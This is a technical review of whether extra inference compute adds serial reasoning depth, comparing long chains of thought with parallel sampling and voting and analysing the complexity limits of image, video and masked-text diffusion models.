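Loops and written chains use extra computation to continue from earlier results, while parallel sampling uses it to answer the same question several times from the start. The model chooses its tokens at random, and no attempt uses results from the others. A fixed rule then selects one answer. Majority voting selects the most common answer, and best-of-n selects whichever of the n attempts gets the highest score from a test program or a second model. Researchers also report coverage, the share of questions for which at least one attempt is right. No selection rule's accuracy can exceed coverage, and most rules fall below it because they sometimes pick a wrong attempt when a right one was available.

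### Depth and cost

A 96-layer model that writes a single chain of 32,768 tokens can perform up to 3,145,728 layer steps in sequence. If it splits the same budget into 16 chains of 2,048 tokens each, the limit falls to 196,608. In general, N chains that share B tokens have B/N tokens each, so the maximum serial depth falls by a factor of N. Voting adds only constant depth, since majority gates can count the answers. A judge that writes a chain before scoring adds that chain's length only once, because it can score all the attempts at the same time.

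Splitting the token budget across several chains saves time and money. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a chain of 32,768 tokens requires about 537 million comparisons in each attention head, while 16 chains of 2,048 tokens require about 34 million in total. The 16 chains can also run in parallel and finish in a sixteenth of the time or less. Most of the experiments below match the number of tokens or attempts, and matching tokens understates how much computation the long chain uses.

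### Replacing steps with guesses

A chain that is too short for a problem can still reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a problem has 20 steps, each depending on the one before and each with two possible outcomes. A solver with no room to work them out guesses every step with probability 1/2 of being right. All 20 guesses are right once in 2²⁰ attempts, so it takes about a million samples on average to get one correct run. A solver with room for ten of the steps has to guess only the other ten, which takes about a thousand samples. Each further step that the chain works out halves the number of samples, while the chain grows by only one step. (Guessing is affordable when only about log n steps are missing, which is also why circuits can replace chains of that length.)

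Someone still has to pick out the correct run. With a reliable check, a few million samples are enough, but a vote on a yes-or-no question needs far more. If the failed runs split evenly between yes and no, the right answer gets about 50.00005% of the votes, and it takes around a trillion votes for a lead that small to exceed the usual random variation.

Parallel sampling works better than a longer chain when each attempt is long enough to solve the whole problem and fails only through random slips. A model that gets a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, with independent errors, is right 98% of the time after a vote of 25. But voting amplifies the most common answer, even when it is wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 15%.

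Both patterns occur in practice. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tested four models on seven benchmarks with up to 128 attempts per question. As the number of votes increased, accuracy rose toward 100% on some questions and fell toward zero on others. Most questions needed only a few attempts, but a minority that benefited from many raised the number needed for the best overall score. When Qwen2.5-7B answered a set of competition problems with majority voting, the average question needed only 9% of the attempts that gave the highest overall score.

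When checking an answer takes little compute, the right answer doesn't have to be common among the samples. A proof checker or a set of software tests can pick out a correct solution even if it appears in only 1% of attempts, and 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the attempts all lack the same idea or make the same mistake, however, sampling more of them doesn't help.

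### A task that favors long chains

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the guessing argument for networks. The input lists the links of a network made of two identical, separate parts, and names a starting point and two targets. Exactly one target is in the same part as the starting point. The model has to identify that target, so a random guess is right half the time.

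The theorem assumes that TC0 does not contain L, the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory. Under that assumption, a single chain of polynomial length solves every instance, while a majority vote over constant-length chains does barely better than guessing on some inputs, even with polynomially many chains. Voting fails because the whole procedure stays in TC0. A constant number of forward passes is a constant-depth circuit, polynomially many copies can run in parallel, and the vote adds one gate. Random sampling doesn't help, because for each input length some fixed list of random bits works for every input and can be built into the circuit.

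The same depth count applies to chain lengths between constant and polynomial. A vote over polynomially many chains of T tokens corresponds to a circuit with depth proportional to T. If the stronger form of NC ≠ P holds, no such vote can solve the circuit value problem at every input length when T is a fixed power of log n.

Mirtaheri and colleagues modeled a chain as a series of lookups, each of which reveals the neighbors of one point. If the two parts are simple paths of m points, m − 1 lookups are enough to walk from the start to its target. With (m − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, accuracy is exactly 50%, because the lookups miss at least one link at the same place on both paths. Swapping the ends of the paths at that place would change the answer without changing the result of any lookup. Voting among such chains also gives 50% accuracy, however many are sampled.

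They also analyzed a network with d junctions in a row, where a short route of k links and a long route of 2k links both lead from each junction to the next. Nothing distinguishes the two routes until a chain has followed one for k links. A chain with slightly more than 2kd lookups almost always reaches the end. With slightly fewer than 1.5kd, its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows, even though the shortest path has only kd links. Voting can make up for this shortage of lookups only with exponentially many chains.

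The weak point is the lookup model, which Mirtaheri and colleagues support with experiments but not a proof. A transformer with enough layers can follow several links in one pass, and depth proportional to log n is enough to determine connectivity in general. So the exponential gap applies to models that explore a network link by link.

The small transformers they trained did behave that way. Each had four layers and learned to write one of three kinds of chain: the shortest path to the target, the final path from a depth-first search, or the full record of that search, including wrong turns. On networks with five junctions, the models that wrote the full record always found a valid route. The models that wrote only the final path found one 11% of the time, and the shortest-path models never found one. The shortest-path models couldn't identify the short branch and in effect chose at random,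 which by the paper's formula succeeds once in 48 attempts with three junctions and once in 768 with five. Even with a perfect check on every attempt, reaching 95% accuracy at those rates takes about 110 and 1,770 attempts.

Two-layer models needed even longer chains. They failed on the larger networks unless the chain also recorded each backtracking step. This fits the idea that a model with less depth per token has to write more tokens.

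Three open 32-billion-parameter language models showed a similar pattern on a smaller network of 34 points. Mirtaheri and colleagues cut the chains off at various lengths up to 4,096 tokens and took votes over up to 64 of them. Below about a thousand tokens, accuracy stayed near chance regardless of the number of chains. This threshold overstates how much serial work the task takes, because the models used many of the early tokens to describe their plan and had not been trained to be brief.

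It is less clear whether voting is a good use of tokens once the chains are long enough. For the small transformers, the paper reports that one longer chain always beat several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Its discussion nevertheless concludes that parallel sampling eventually becomes more efficient. That conclusion is the more plausible general rule, since extra tokens don't help a chain that has already finished the search.

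### Voting on long sums

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long models can carry out a plan they are given. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99, and the model has to add up the numbers for a list of words. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

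In a test of whether voting could replace written reasoning, Gemma 3 12B received two words per turn. In one condition, it reasoned in writing before giving each new total. In the other, it gave enough direct answers to use as many tokens as the reasoning did, and the most common answer counted. Voting was slightly better than a single direct answer but far worse than written reasoning. Voting on every turn could have removed random errors before they affected later totals, so the small improvement suggests that most of the errors were systematic.

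This is a direct comparison at equal token counts, but it covers only one model of moderate size. Sinha and colleagues point out that adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so the task is not inherently serial. The gap therefore reflects what the model had learned to do in one pass, rather than a limit on all transformers. They also tested products of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably lie outside TC0. Models without written reasoning failed at multiplying just two matrices, which is far too few for a limit on serial depth to be the cause.

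### Asking a finished chain to continue

Two well-known methods from 2025 make a model reason for longer. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, which replaces the marker that ends the model's reasoning with the word "Wait". Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck used reinforcement learning to train a model to control the length of its reasoning. With both methods, accuracy rose as the reasoning got longer.

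Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, applied the "Wait" method repeatedly to three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 82.2% of a set of school math problems with its usual 385 tokens of reasoning. With more insertions, its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. When the researchers instead divided about 16,000 tokens among independent chains and took a vote, accuracy rose about 10 points above the starting level. Accuracy also rose and then fell with longer chains for the other models and on two harder benchmarks.

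Ghosal and colleagues call even the initial gain an illusion. They found that answers became more varied with each inserted "Wait", and argue that this variation makes correct answers more likely at first, but less likely once the answers are spread too widely. Their mathematical illustration treats answers as points on a line with a single peak of reward, which is very unlike a math problem. Spread and accuracy changed together in their measurements, but this doesn't rule out that the first few insertions led the models to fix real mistakes.

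Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, had models revise their answers to competition problems for 40 more rounds, each starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Two models got steadily worse, while three others improved at first and then fluctuated. Revisions turned a wrong answer into a right one in fewer than 10% of cases, and the 32-billion-parameter version of R1 kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time. For the same number of tokens, independent attempts increased coverage much more. The 32-billion-parameter R1 scored 73% with 16 attempts and a vote, compared with 60% with two attempts, which are too few for a vote to help.

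The same study is often cited for its finding that correct solutions are on average shorter than incorrect ones to the same question. This doesn't show that length causes errors, because a model that has made a mistake may write more to try to recover from it. Zeng and colleagues also found that limits below 16,000 tokens significantly reduced scores on the competition problems, so the models needed long, though not unlimited, chains.

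### Why revision gets stuck

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with a procedure in which the model sees its previous solution and answers again. Independent attempts did better in math and programming. The paper tested three possible reasons for the difference.

One possible explanation for the gap was that only the independent attempts were put to a vote. Giving the sequential attempts the same selection rule narrowed the gap in programming but didn't close it. A second explanation was that earlier solutions make the prompt longer, but adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code barely changed the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was 63.2% with the code and 62.2% without it. The evidence was stronger for the remaining explanation, a lack of exploration. Models that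 could see an earlier solution reasoned much less and often repeated it, sometimes word for word. In one example, Qwen3-14B used the same faulty argument twice in a row to reach 147, when the correct answer was 735.

Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions rather than the number of tokens, so the sequential procedure used less computation because its later rounds were shorter. It also usually kept only the solution and discarded the earlier reasoning, which left each new round little else to build on.

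Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem more broadly in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, testing 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The methods had a model summarize its last answer and try again, criticize and revise it, or combine several earlier answers. Within four rounds, 54% of runs entered what they call an attractor, a set of answers that the process rarely leaves. That is harmless if the answers are right. But when two runs on the same question both ended in attractors, 15% of the time one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other included a right one.

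Their remedy was to pick a different model at random for each response, on the theory that a mistake that traps one model may not trap another. Runs with GPT OSS 120B and two weaker models reached an attractor early about 21 percentage points less often than runs with GPT OSS 120B alone. They also solved 3.3 points more problems at some stage than the same number of independent attempts from the same mix of models, so sequential work can reach solutions that sampling misses. But the mixture was also more likely to abandon a right answer, and a constant mix had lower final accuracy than the strongest model alone. Only a schedule that balanced exploring with keeping good answers raised final accuracy, by about 2 points.

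### What separates the two sets of results

The studies differ in how they lengthen the chain, and also in what they compare it with:

| Study | How the chain gets longer | The parallel attempts | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, small models | Training on longer chains | Chains too short to finish | Long chain |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, language models | Later cutoff, with "wait" if the model stops early | Chains cut off early | Long chain |
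| Sinha and colleagues | Reasoning before each answer | Direct answers | Long chain |
| Ghosal and colleagues | "Wait" after the chain has ended | Complete chains | Parallel |
| Zeng and colleagues | "Wait" or "Alternatively" after an answer | Complete chains | Parallel |
| Gu and colleagues | A request to answer again | Complete chains | Parallel |
| Rance and colleagues | Requests to revise or combine answers | Complete chains | Mostly parallel with one model, sequential with a mixture |

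All four studies that favor parallel sampling lengthen chains by prompting rather than training. That explains part of the conflict, but the language models in the network task were also prompted with the word "wait" and still benefited from longer chains. The third column fits the results better, since long chains won where the parallel attempts had no room to finish the task, and parallel sampling won where every attempt was already a complete chain. In the school math test by Ghosal and colleagues, for example, 16,000 tokens are enough for about 41 chains of the usual length. Each of those chains had the model's usual serial depth, and the single chain gained extra depth only after it had reached an answer.

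These results are therefore consistent with the depth count. A revision can build on everything before it, so it offers more serial depth than a fresh attempt. But a model that repeats its last answer doesn't use that depth.

Training can change this. Mirtaheri and colleagues started with a model that wrote only final paths and repeatedly trained it on its own chains that had reached a target. On networks with three junctions, its success rate rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds, and its chains grew longer. It learned to go back after a wrong turn, which its original training examples had never shown. This result comes from a small model on one artificial task. None of the studies in the table makes the comparison that would settle the matter, between a language model trained to reason for longer on ordinary problems and a vote over complete chains using the same amount of computation.

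### Threads that communicate

The parallel attempts that beat forced revision already used both long chains and a vote. *Second Thought* (2026) describes several other systems that also let parallel threads exchange results while they work. In some, a model splits a task into parts, starts a separate thread for each and joins the results. In others, the threads share an attention cache, the store of vectors from earlier positions, so each can read what the others are writing. The *Second Thought* method runs additional branches while an AI agent is acting and observing, then appends their text to the main chain without a vote.

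The serial depth of such a system is the longest path through its threads. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, starts three threads of 2,000, 1,200 and 500 tokens, waits for all three to finish, and writes 500 more. It has written 5,200 tokens in total, but its serial depth is 1,000 + 2,000 + 500 = 3,500 tokens. The slowest thread also determines the waiting time, a drawback that *Second Thought* points out.

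Communication lets parallel chains divide up one large computation, but it doesn't let them take more dependent steps in the same time than one uninterrupted chain could. At one gate per token, a single chain needs a million tokens for the circuit with a million gates in ten levels. A thousand isolated chains are no faster, since each has to evaluate the whole circuit, and voting among them only corrects occasional errors. A thousand threads that can read one another's results could divide each level between them and finish in about 1,010 rounds. If each gate instead needs the output of the one before, all three arrangements take a million rounds.

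How much threads can share depends on the design. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) compares branches as they run and stops those that deviate from the general trend. This saves tokens, but the branches don't share intermediate results. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) allows much more sharing, with a model that reads from and writes to several streams of text in every forward pass. With ten streams, each pass returns ten tokens to the first layer instead of one, so more intermediate results can carry over to the next pass, but the number of layers per pass stays the same.

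Many systems exchange results only at set points, which *HeavySkill* (2026) criticizes because a fixed schedule for branching and merging can't respond to how the reasoning is going. Recursive self-aggregation, one of the methods Rance and colleagues tested, exchanges results in rounds. It keeps 12 answers at a time, and the model writes each new answer after reading a random few from the previous round. Five rounds take 60 attempts, the same number as their parallel baseline, but a line of reasoning can continue through all five.

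That method also got stuck fastest. With GPT OSS 120B on olympiad problems, 89% of its runs reached an attractor within four rounds, compared with 50% for summarizing and trying again. Rance and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of answers in each round, which creates more chances to reach an attractor. Sharing work between threads allows each to build on the others, but it reduces the independence that makes a vote useful.

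## Why more denoising steps need not add serial computation in image and video diffusion

Diffusion models generate images and video in a series of denoising steps, each starting from the output of the one before. A model with L layers and T steps could therefore in principle do up to L × T layer computations in sequence, as with a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues argue that a well-trained diffusion model gets little of this serial depth, as do Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*. The two teams overlap, and both arguments start from what training teaches the network to compute.

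### Noise, the score and denoising

Training adds random noise to real examples. Let w₀ be a clean example, such as the pixel values of an image, and let σ² be the amount of noise, between 0 and 1. The noisy version is

w_t = √(1 − σ²) w₀ + σz,

where z comes from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. With σ² = 0 this is the clean example, and with σ² close to 1 it is almost pure noise. Most models also receive an input, such as a caption or the first frames of a video.

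A neural network, called the backbone, learns to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy sample given the input. The score points in a direction that makes the sample more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step, the backbone estimates the score, and the sampling program moves the sample a short way in that direction and lowers the noise level. Models often take dozens or hundreds of steps, and each step can begin only after the previous one has finished.

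A diffusion model learns to make every intermediate sample a noisier version of the final output, which leaves no obvious place to store intermediate results, whereas a chain of thought can contain anything that helps, such as a running total.

### Recovering the answer from one call

Many prediction problems have only one right answer. If the input determines w₀, the noisy samples follow a bell curve with center √(1 − σ²) w₀ and variance σ². The score then has an exact formula:

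s = (√(1 − σ²) w₀ − w_t) / σ².

Solving for the answer gives

w₀ = (σ²s + w_t) / √(1 − σ²).

Suppose the answer is the single number 3 and σ² = 0.36, so √(1 − σ²) = 0.8 and the bell curve is centered at 2.4. For a noisy sample w_t = 3.0, the exact score is (2.4 − 3.0)/0.36 ≈ −1.67. The formula then returns (−0.6 + 3.0)/0.8 = 3.

The formula gives the same answer for any noisy sample. For w_t = 0, the score is about 6.67, and the formula again returns 2.4/0.8 = 3. Choosing w_t = 0 requires no knowledge of the answer, so the backbone must have computed the answer from the input. A backbone that computes the exact score has therefore solved the problem in one pass, and the remaining steps only move the sample toward an answer that was already available.

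Real backbones estimate the score with some error, and the formula magnifies that error at high noise levels. An error of 0.1 shifts the recovered answer by 0.045 in this example, but by 0.99 when σ² = 0.99. Later steps, at lower noise, can correct much of this error. Extra steps can therefore make an output more accurate even when they don't help work out the answer.

### Two theorems

Diaz Chao and colleagues apply the formula to video of a deterministic process, in which the opening frames fix everything that follows. They prove that if a diffusion model solves such a prediction problem, and its backbone is a TC0 network that computes the exact score, then predicting the final state is itself a TC0 problem. In the proof, they run the backbone once on a blank video, use the formula to recover the whole future video, and read the final state from the last frames. They assume that a fixed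 number of frames reveals the full state, as two frames reveal the position and velocity of every ball on a table.

Under the usual assumptions about precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC0. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that colliding billiard balls can carry out the operations of a logic circuit, which makes predicting their motion P-complete in general. If TC0 ≠ P, no fixed-depth diffusion model with an exact score can solve this prediction problem, however many denoising steps it takes.

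The theorem by Liu and colleagues also covers problems with several right answers. It relies on a bound that Gen Li and Yuling Yan proved in 2024 for the difference between the distribution a diffusion model samples from and the correct one:

difference ≤ c × (d (log T)³/T + ε √(log T)).

Here T is the number of steps, ε is the average error in the score, and c is a constant. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which the answers can vary (one for points on a line, two for points on a surface). If d stays fixed as the input grows and ε is small enough, some fixed number of steps makes the model right more than half the time at every input length. The whole computation then has constant depth, so even infinitely many steps wouldn't let the model solve problems outside the class.

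The proof removes the randomness by building a fixed list of random seeds into the circuit for each input length, as in the argument about voting over short chains. It gives no efficient way to find that list, so the theorem places the problem in non-uniform TC0, where circuits for different lengths need not come from one procedure. Concluding that such a model can't solve P-complete problems therefore requires assuming that P is not contained in this larger class. The theorem shows that the number of steps needn't grow with the input, but that fixed number could still be large.

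The output of a video model does grow with the length of the video, which can take it outside Liu and colleagues' theorem. Diaz Chao and colleagues allow longer outputs but require a single right answer. A puzzle with many valid solutions, each longer for larger puzzles, can fall outside both results. (Masked text diffusion, which fills in blanks instead of removing Gaussian noise, needs a theorem of its own.)

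### How an inaccurate score escapes

Both theorems require an accurate score. Liu and colleagues' bound allows a small average error, and Diaz Chao and colleagues cite that result for approximate scores. If the error is large, the bound becomes useless because its second term grows with the number of steps.

A network that doesn't have to match the score can be far more powerful. *Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (Liu, 2025) constructs one whose denoising steps can simulate any Turing machine. The sample's position stores the machine's counters, and the network supplies the force that moves the sample. The intermediate samples then hold partial results, as written tokens do, instead of noisy copies of the answer. A different training objective could in principle train a network to use its steps this way. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) argues that continuous diffusion models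 for text can reach TC^1, as looped transformers can. This is compatible with the theorems if the network acts as the repeated block of a loop and doesn't have to match a score.

The exception matters most for the problems the theorems are supposed to rule out. If TC0 ≠ P, a fixed-depth backbone can't compute the exact score for a P-complete problem, because if it could, a single call would solve the problem. Its score must therefore be wrong on some inputs, so the exact-score argument no longer limits what repeated steps can do. For example, a backbone deep enough to follow three collisions might work out the first three in one pass, read them from the partly denoised video in the next pass, and continue with three more.

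Training does little to teach a model to relay results from one denoising step to the next. At each noise level, the backbone trains on noisy versions of correct videos, never on its own partly denoised outputs. Diaz Chao and colleagues also expect larger models to estimate the score better, which would bring them closer to the case the theorems cover. Neither point is a proof, so experiments are needed to determine whether trained models relay results this way.

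### The bouncing-ball experiment

Diaz Chao and colleagues trained video models to predict the motion of identical balls that move without friction in a square box and bounce off the walls and one another. Each model saw five frames and had to generate the rest of a video of 25, 33, 41 or 49 frames. The team used 20,000 training videos for each setting and 1,024 test videos. With five balls, they kept only videos with frequent collisions between balls (at least 8 in a 49-frame video). A single ball hits only the walls, so a formula gives its position at any time without simulating the frames in between.

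The models were diffusion transformers adapted from Wan2.1, an open video generator. The standard version denoised all future frames together. The sequential version generated four frames at a time, denoising each group before starting the next.

The main measure, local error, tests whether short stretches of the generated video obey the laws of motion. For each frame, the researchers measured the balls' positions and velocities five frames earlier in the generated video, simulated the motion forward five frames, and compared the result with the generated frame. They also measured global error, the average distance between the generated balls and their true positions.

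For five balls, the larger models (867 million parameters, 30 layers) had these local errors:

| Video length | Joint, 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | Sequential, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 frames | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.613 |
| 33 frames | 0.746 | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.724 | 0.740 | 0.604 |
| 41 frames | 0.946 | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.606 |
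| 49 frames | 0.991 | 0.931 | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.916 | 0.607 |

The joint model got worse as the videos got longer, while the sequential model stayed level. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 reduced the joint model's error by about 11% at 49 frames, compared with 3% at 25 frames. The larger gain on longer videos could mean that the steps relay a few results, or that longer videos contain more errors to correct. Going beyond 50 steps barely helped and sometimes increased the error, and the joint model remained far behind the sequential one.

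The team also trained models that generate blocks of 8 or 12 frames. At 49 frames with five balls, the local errors were:

| Frames denoised together | Passes in sequence | Smaller model (217 million parameters) | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 | 50 | 1.055 | 0.883 |
| 12 | 200 | 0.762 | 0.716 |
| 8 | 300 | 0.708 | 0.620 |
| 4 | 550 | 0.739 | 0.607 |

At 50 denoising steps per block, blocks of 12 frames take 200 passes in sequence, the same number as the joint model with 200 steps. The larger model's error was 0.716 with blocks and 0.916 without, so the number of passes alone doesn't explain the difference. A finished block gives the next pass a definite result to build on, and a slightly less noisy version of the whole video apparently doesn't do this as well.

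Depth also helped the joint model. Three models used nearly the same computation per pass, with the deeper ones made narrower. Their errors were 1.466 with 10 layers, 1.420 with 20 and 1.172 with 30. Above 30 layers the advantage mostly disappeared. A 60-layer model had nearly the same error as a 30-layer model 1.5 times as wide (0.950 and 0.951), for about the same computation. The researchers suggest that very deep models may be harder to train.

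### What the single ball shows

The comparison with one ball is meant to show that chains of collisions, not long videos, cause the difficulty. For the smaller models the results were:

| Measure | Joint, 25 frames | Sequential, 25 frames | Joint, 49 frames | Sequential, 49 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local error, five balls | 0.799 | 0.664 | 1.055 | 0.739 |
| Local error, one ball | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.246 | 0.220 |
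| Global error, five balls | 1.441 | 1.179 | 2.923 | 2.798 |
| Global error, one ball | 0.310 | 0.162 | 1.417 | 0.471 |

The local errors support the researchers' explanation, since the gap between the two methods nearly vanishes with one ball, but the global errors don't. At 49 frames, the joint model's global error for a single ball was three times that of the sequential model, although this task needs no serial computation. With five balls, the difference was only about 4%, and both methods' predictions ended up far from the true positions. Small errors grow with every collision, so a model can generate believable bounces and still get the balls' later positions wrong.

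The local measure may also favor the sequential model, which generates four frames at a time from finished earlier frames and then has to be consistent over five. Going from one ball to five adds collisions, but it also gives the model more objects to track. A control with five balls that pass through one another would separate these two causes.

Simulating five balls isn't strictly a P-complete problem either. In Fredkin and Toffoli's construction, the balls carry the signals, so larger circuits need more balls. Five balls recorded at a fixed precision have a fixed number of states, so a machine could in theory combine time steps in pairs, as in the shell game. But with 7 bits for each coordinate of position and velocity, there are about 10⁴² states, and no network could store the table this would require.

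The advantage of sequential generation itself looks robust. It persisted across three random seeds, with a larger batch size, and in models initialized from pretrained Wan2.1. Twenty-one volunteers strongly preferred the sequential model's motion in paired comparisons, though the researchers had selected pairs with a large difference in local error. In a variant where each bounce off a wall changed a ball's speed at random, the joint model's error rose from 1.135 to 1.447 between 25 and 49 frames, while the sequential model's fell from 0.826 to 0.727. The theorem doesn't cover that variant, because the opening frames no longer determine the later frames.

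### Step counts for images and depth maps

Liu and colleagues cite several results in which extra denoising steps stop helping. Gains in image generation level off at about 300 steps, and developers can train models to produce nearly the same images in one to four steps. Depth estimation models estimate how far away each part of a photographed scene is, and Liu and colleagues report that one study of them found little difference between 5 and 100 steps.

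*Scaling Properties of Diffusion Models for Perceptual Tasks* (Ravishankar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) is poor support for a plateau after five steps. The study tested between 1 and 100 steps and reports "substantial gains" that follow a power law. If the error follows a power law, going from 5 to 100 steps should reduce it by a larger factor than going from 1 to 5. The final model used 200 steps and combined five separate predictions.

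The power-law improvement in depth estimation with more denoising steps isn't good evidence of serial computation. Combining more predictions from independent noise, which can be done in parallel, also improved accuracy along a power law. Finer steps can also improve a depth map by reducing numerical error. The plateau in image generation is equally hard to interpret, because making a picture look realistic may not require a long chain of dependent steps. Informative tests use tasks that require a longer chain of dependent steps as they grow.

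### Mazes and puzzles

Two studies of video models have looked for reasoning in the denoising steps. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) decoded a model's estimate of the finished video after each step. In maze tasks, the early estimates often showed several routes at once, and all but one faded as the noise decreased. The researchers found similar overlapping candidates in 72% of the 200 examples they inspected. They conclude that the model reasons across denoising steps rather than from frame to frame.

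Replacing the entire video with fresh noise at a single step reduced a video diffusion model's benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step reduced it much less. This shows that later steps depend on information from earlier ones, but not that each step adds new reasoning, because replacing the whole video destroys what the earlier steps produced, while the model can rebuild a single frame from its neighbors.

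Candidate answers that fade during denoising don't require step-by-step reasoning either. Suppose 3 and −3 are equally good answers, and a backbone has found both in its first pass. With σ² = 0.99 and a noisy sample of 1, the best estimate of the clean answer is 0.88, a compromise between the two. With σ² = 0.36 and the same sample, the best estimate is almost exactly 3. In a video, a compromise like the first would look like a faint picture of both routes. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates are too coherent to be ordinary blur, but an average of several coherent routes would look coherent too. Their examples of self-correction are harder to explain this way. In one, the model first drew the wrong number of cubes and fixed it several steps later. Wang and colleagues don't report how often such corrections happen.

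Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, measured when a video model's route becomes fixed, using mazes in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping into a lake. They tested Wan2.2, a later version of the model that Diaz Chao and colleagues adapted. In 4 × 4 mazes, the pattern of movement after 5 of 40 denoising steps was already 93% similar to the final one, and by step 10 the match was almost perfect. Larger mazes needed somewhat more steps.

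This can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that noise did the most damage around steps 20 to 30. Both results fit a plan that forms early and that later steps preserve. If noise destroys the plan early, the model can still form another, but by step 25 it has far fewer steps left to do so. Five passes through a 40-layer network allow up to 200 layer steps. Early commitment therefore doesn't rule out some serial computation across denoising steps, but it does suggest that most of the remaining 35 add little to the plan.

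Newman and colleagues used this by running many samples for only a few steps, scoring the early routes with a program that had the lakes' locations, and finishing the best ones. With a limit of 400 network passes, this solved 19.7% of 10 × 10 mazes, compared with 9.9% when they finished every sample, so the passes were more useful for trying new plans than for refining old ones.

Success also fell sharply with the length of the route. The model solved most mazes that needed up to 9 moves and fewer than 10% of those that needed 13 or more, while the number of lakes made almost no difference. For routes of 10 to 13 moves, ordinary sampling succeeded 7% of the time and early selection 16%. When the researchers also started each new video from the last good frame of the previous one, up to three times, success rose to 67%, with up to three times as many passes. Newman and colleagues suspect this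 helped simply because a single video may be too short for the elf to walk the whole route. It still looks like a gain from serial computation, since each video builds on the result of the previous one.

Using fewer steps may also have a drawback. A version of HunyuanVideo-1.5 trained to need only 8 steps broke the rules of the maze in 77.5% of its failures on the smallest grids, compared with 32.5% for Wan2.2. Newman and colleagues attribute the difference to the shortened denoising, though the two models differ in other ways.

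Generating frames in order wouldn't necessarily help with a maze, where a good first move depends on what lies at the far end. Diaz Chao and colleagues accept this and recommend sequential generation only where its order matches that of the dependencies. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that instead denoises a coarse plan for the whole video before filling in the details. For Sudoku, Liu cites experiments by Wewer and colleagues in which a diffusion model that denoised all the digits together solved easy puzzles but failed on hard ones. It did best when it finished one digit at a time.

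## What text diffusion models can compute step by step

Like the Sudoku model that finished one digit at a time, most text diffusion models finish some parts of the output first and use them as clues for the rest. Gaussian noise makes little sense for tokens, since nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "seven". Masked diffusion, the most common alternative, replaces tokens with blanks, and the model fills in some of the blanks at each denoising step.

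*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes how masked diffusion works for text. In training, a program picks a random masking rate between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token of a text with that probability. A transformer then predicts the missing tokens from the ones that remain. To generate text, the model starts with a prompt followed by blanks. Each pass gives probabilities for every blank at once. The program running the process, called a sampler, then fixes the tokens at some positions, and the next pass reads them along with the prompt. Attention usually runs in both directions, so a filled-in token can influence the positions before and after it.

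A filled token can serve the same purpose as a token in a chain of thought, because it feeds a result from the top layer back into the first. If the output has room for both intermediate work and an answer, the model can fill in the work first. For the same number of steps, the upper limit on serial depth is the same as for a chain of thought, but each diffusion step can fill in many tokens instead of one.

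### Why the order of filling matters

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) proves two kinds of results that seem to conflict. The first kind assumes, as earlier theoretical work did, that the sampler chooses positions at random and that the model predicts every blank perfectly, whichever other tokens are visible. At constant precision, such a model can solve only problems in AC0, just like a single forward pass.

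This is because a random sampler may choose the position of the final answer first, while all the working is still blank. A perfect predictor has to get the answer right even then, in a single pass, so any working it fills in later can't have been necessary. The theorems about Gaussian diffusion rely on the same argument, with pure noise in place of the blanks.

For a problem that a single pass can't solve, the two assumptions can't both hold. Svete and Sabharwal therefore replace the random choice with a planner, a transformer that reads the partly filled text and decides which positions to fill next. The predictor then has to be right only about the blanks the planner chooses, so it never has to give the answer before the working. On an input of length N, they show that such a model:

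- solves exactly the problems in AC0 with a constant number of steps and polynomially many positions to write on;
- solves exactly the problems in ACᵈ with about (log N)ᵈ steps and polynomially many positions, where ACᵈ is like AC0 but allows circuits of depth (log N)ᵈ;
- can do anything a chain of thought of T tokens can do in T steps, with about (N + T)² positions;
- stays within P if the number of steps and positions is polynomial.

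As d grows, the second result covers all of NC. (It follows from an equivalence with padded looped transformers.)

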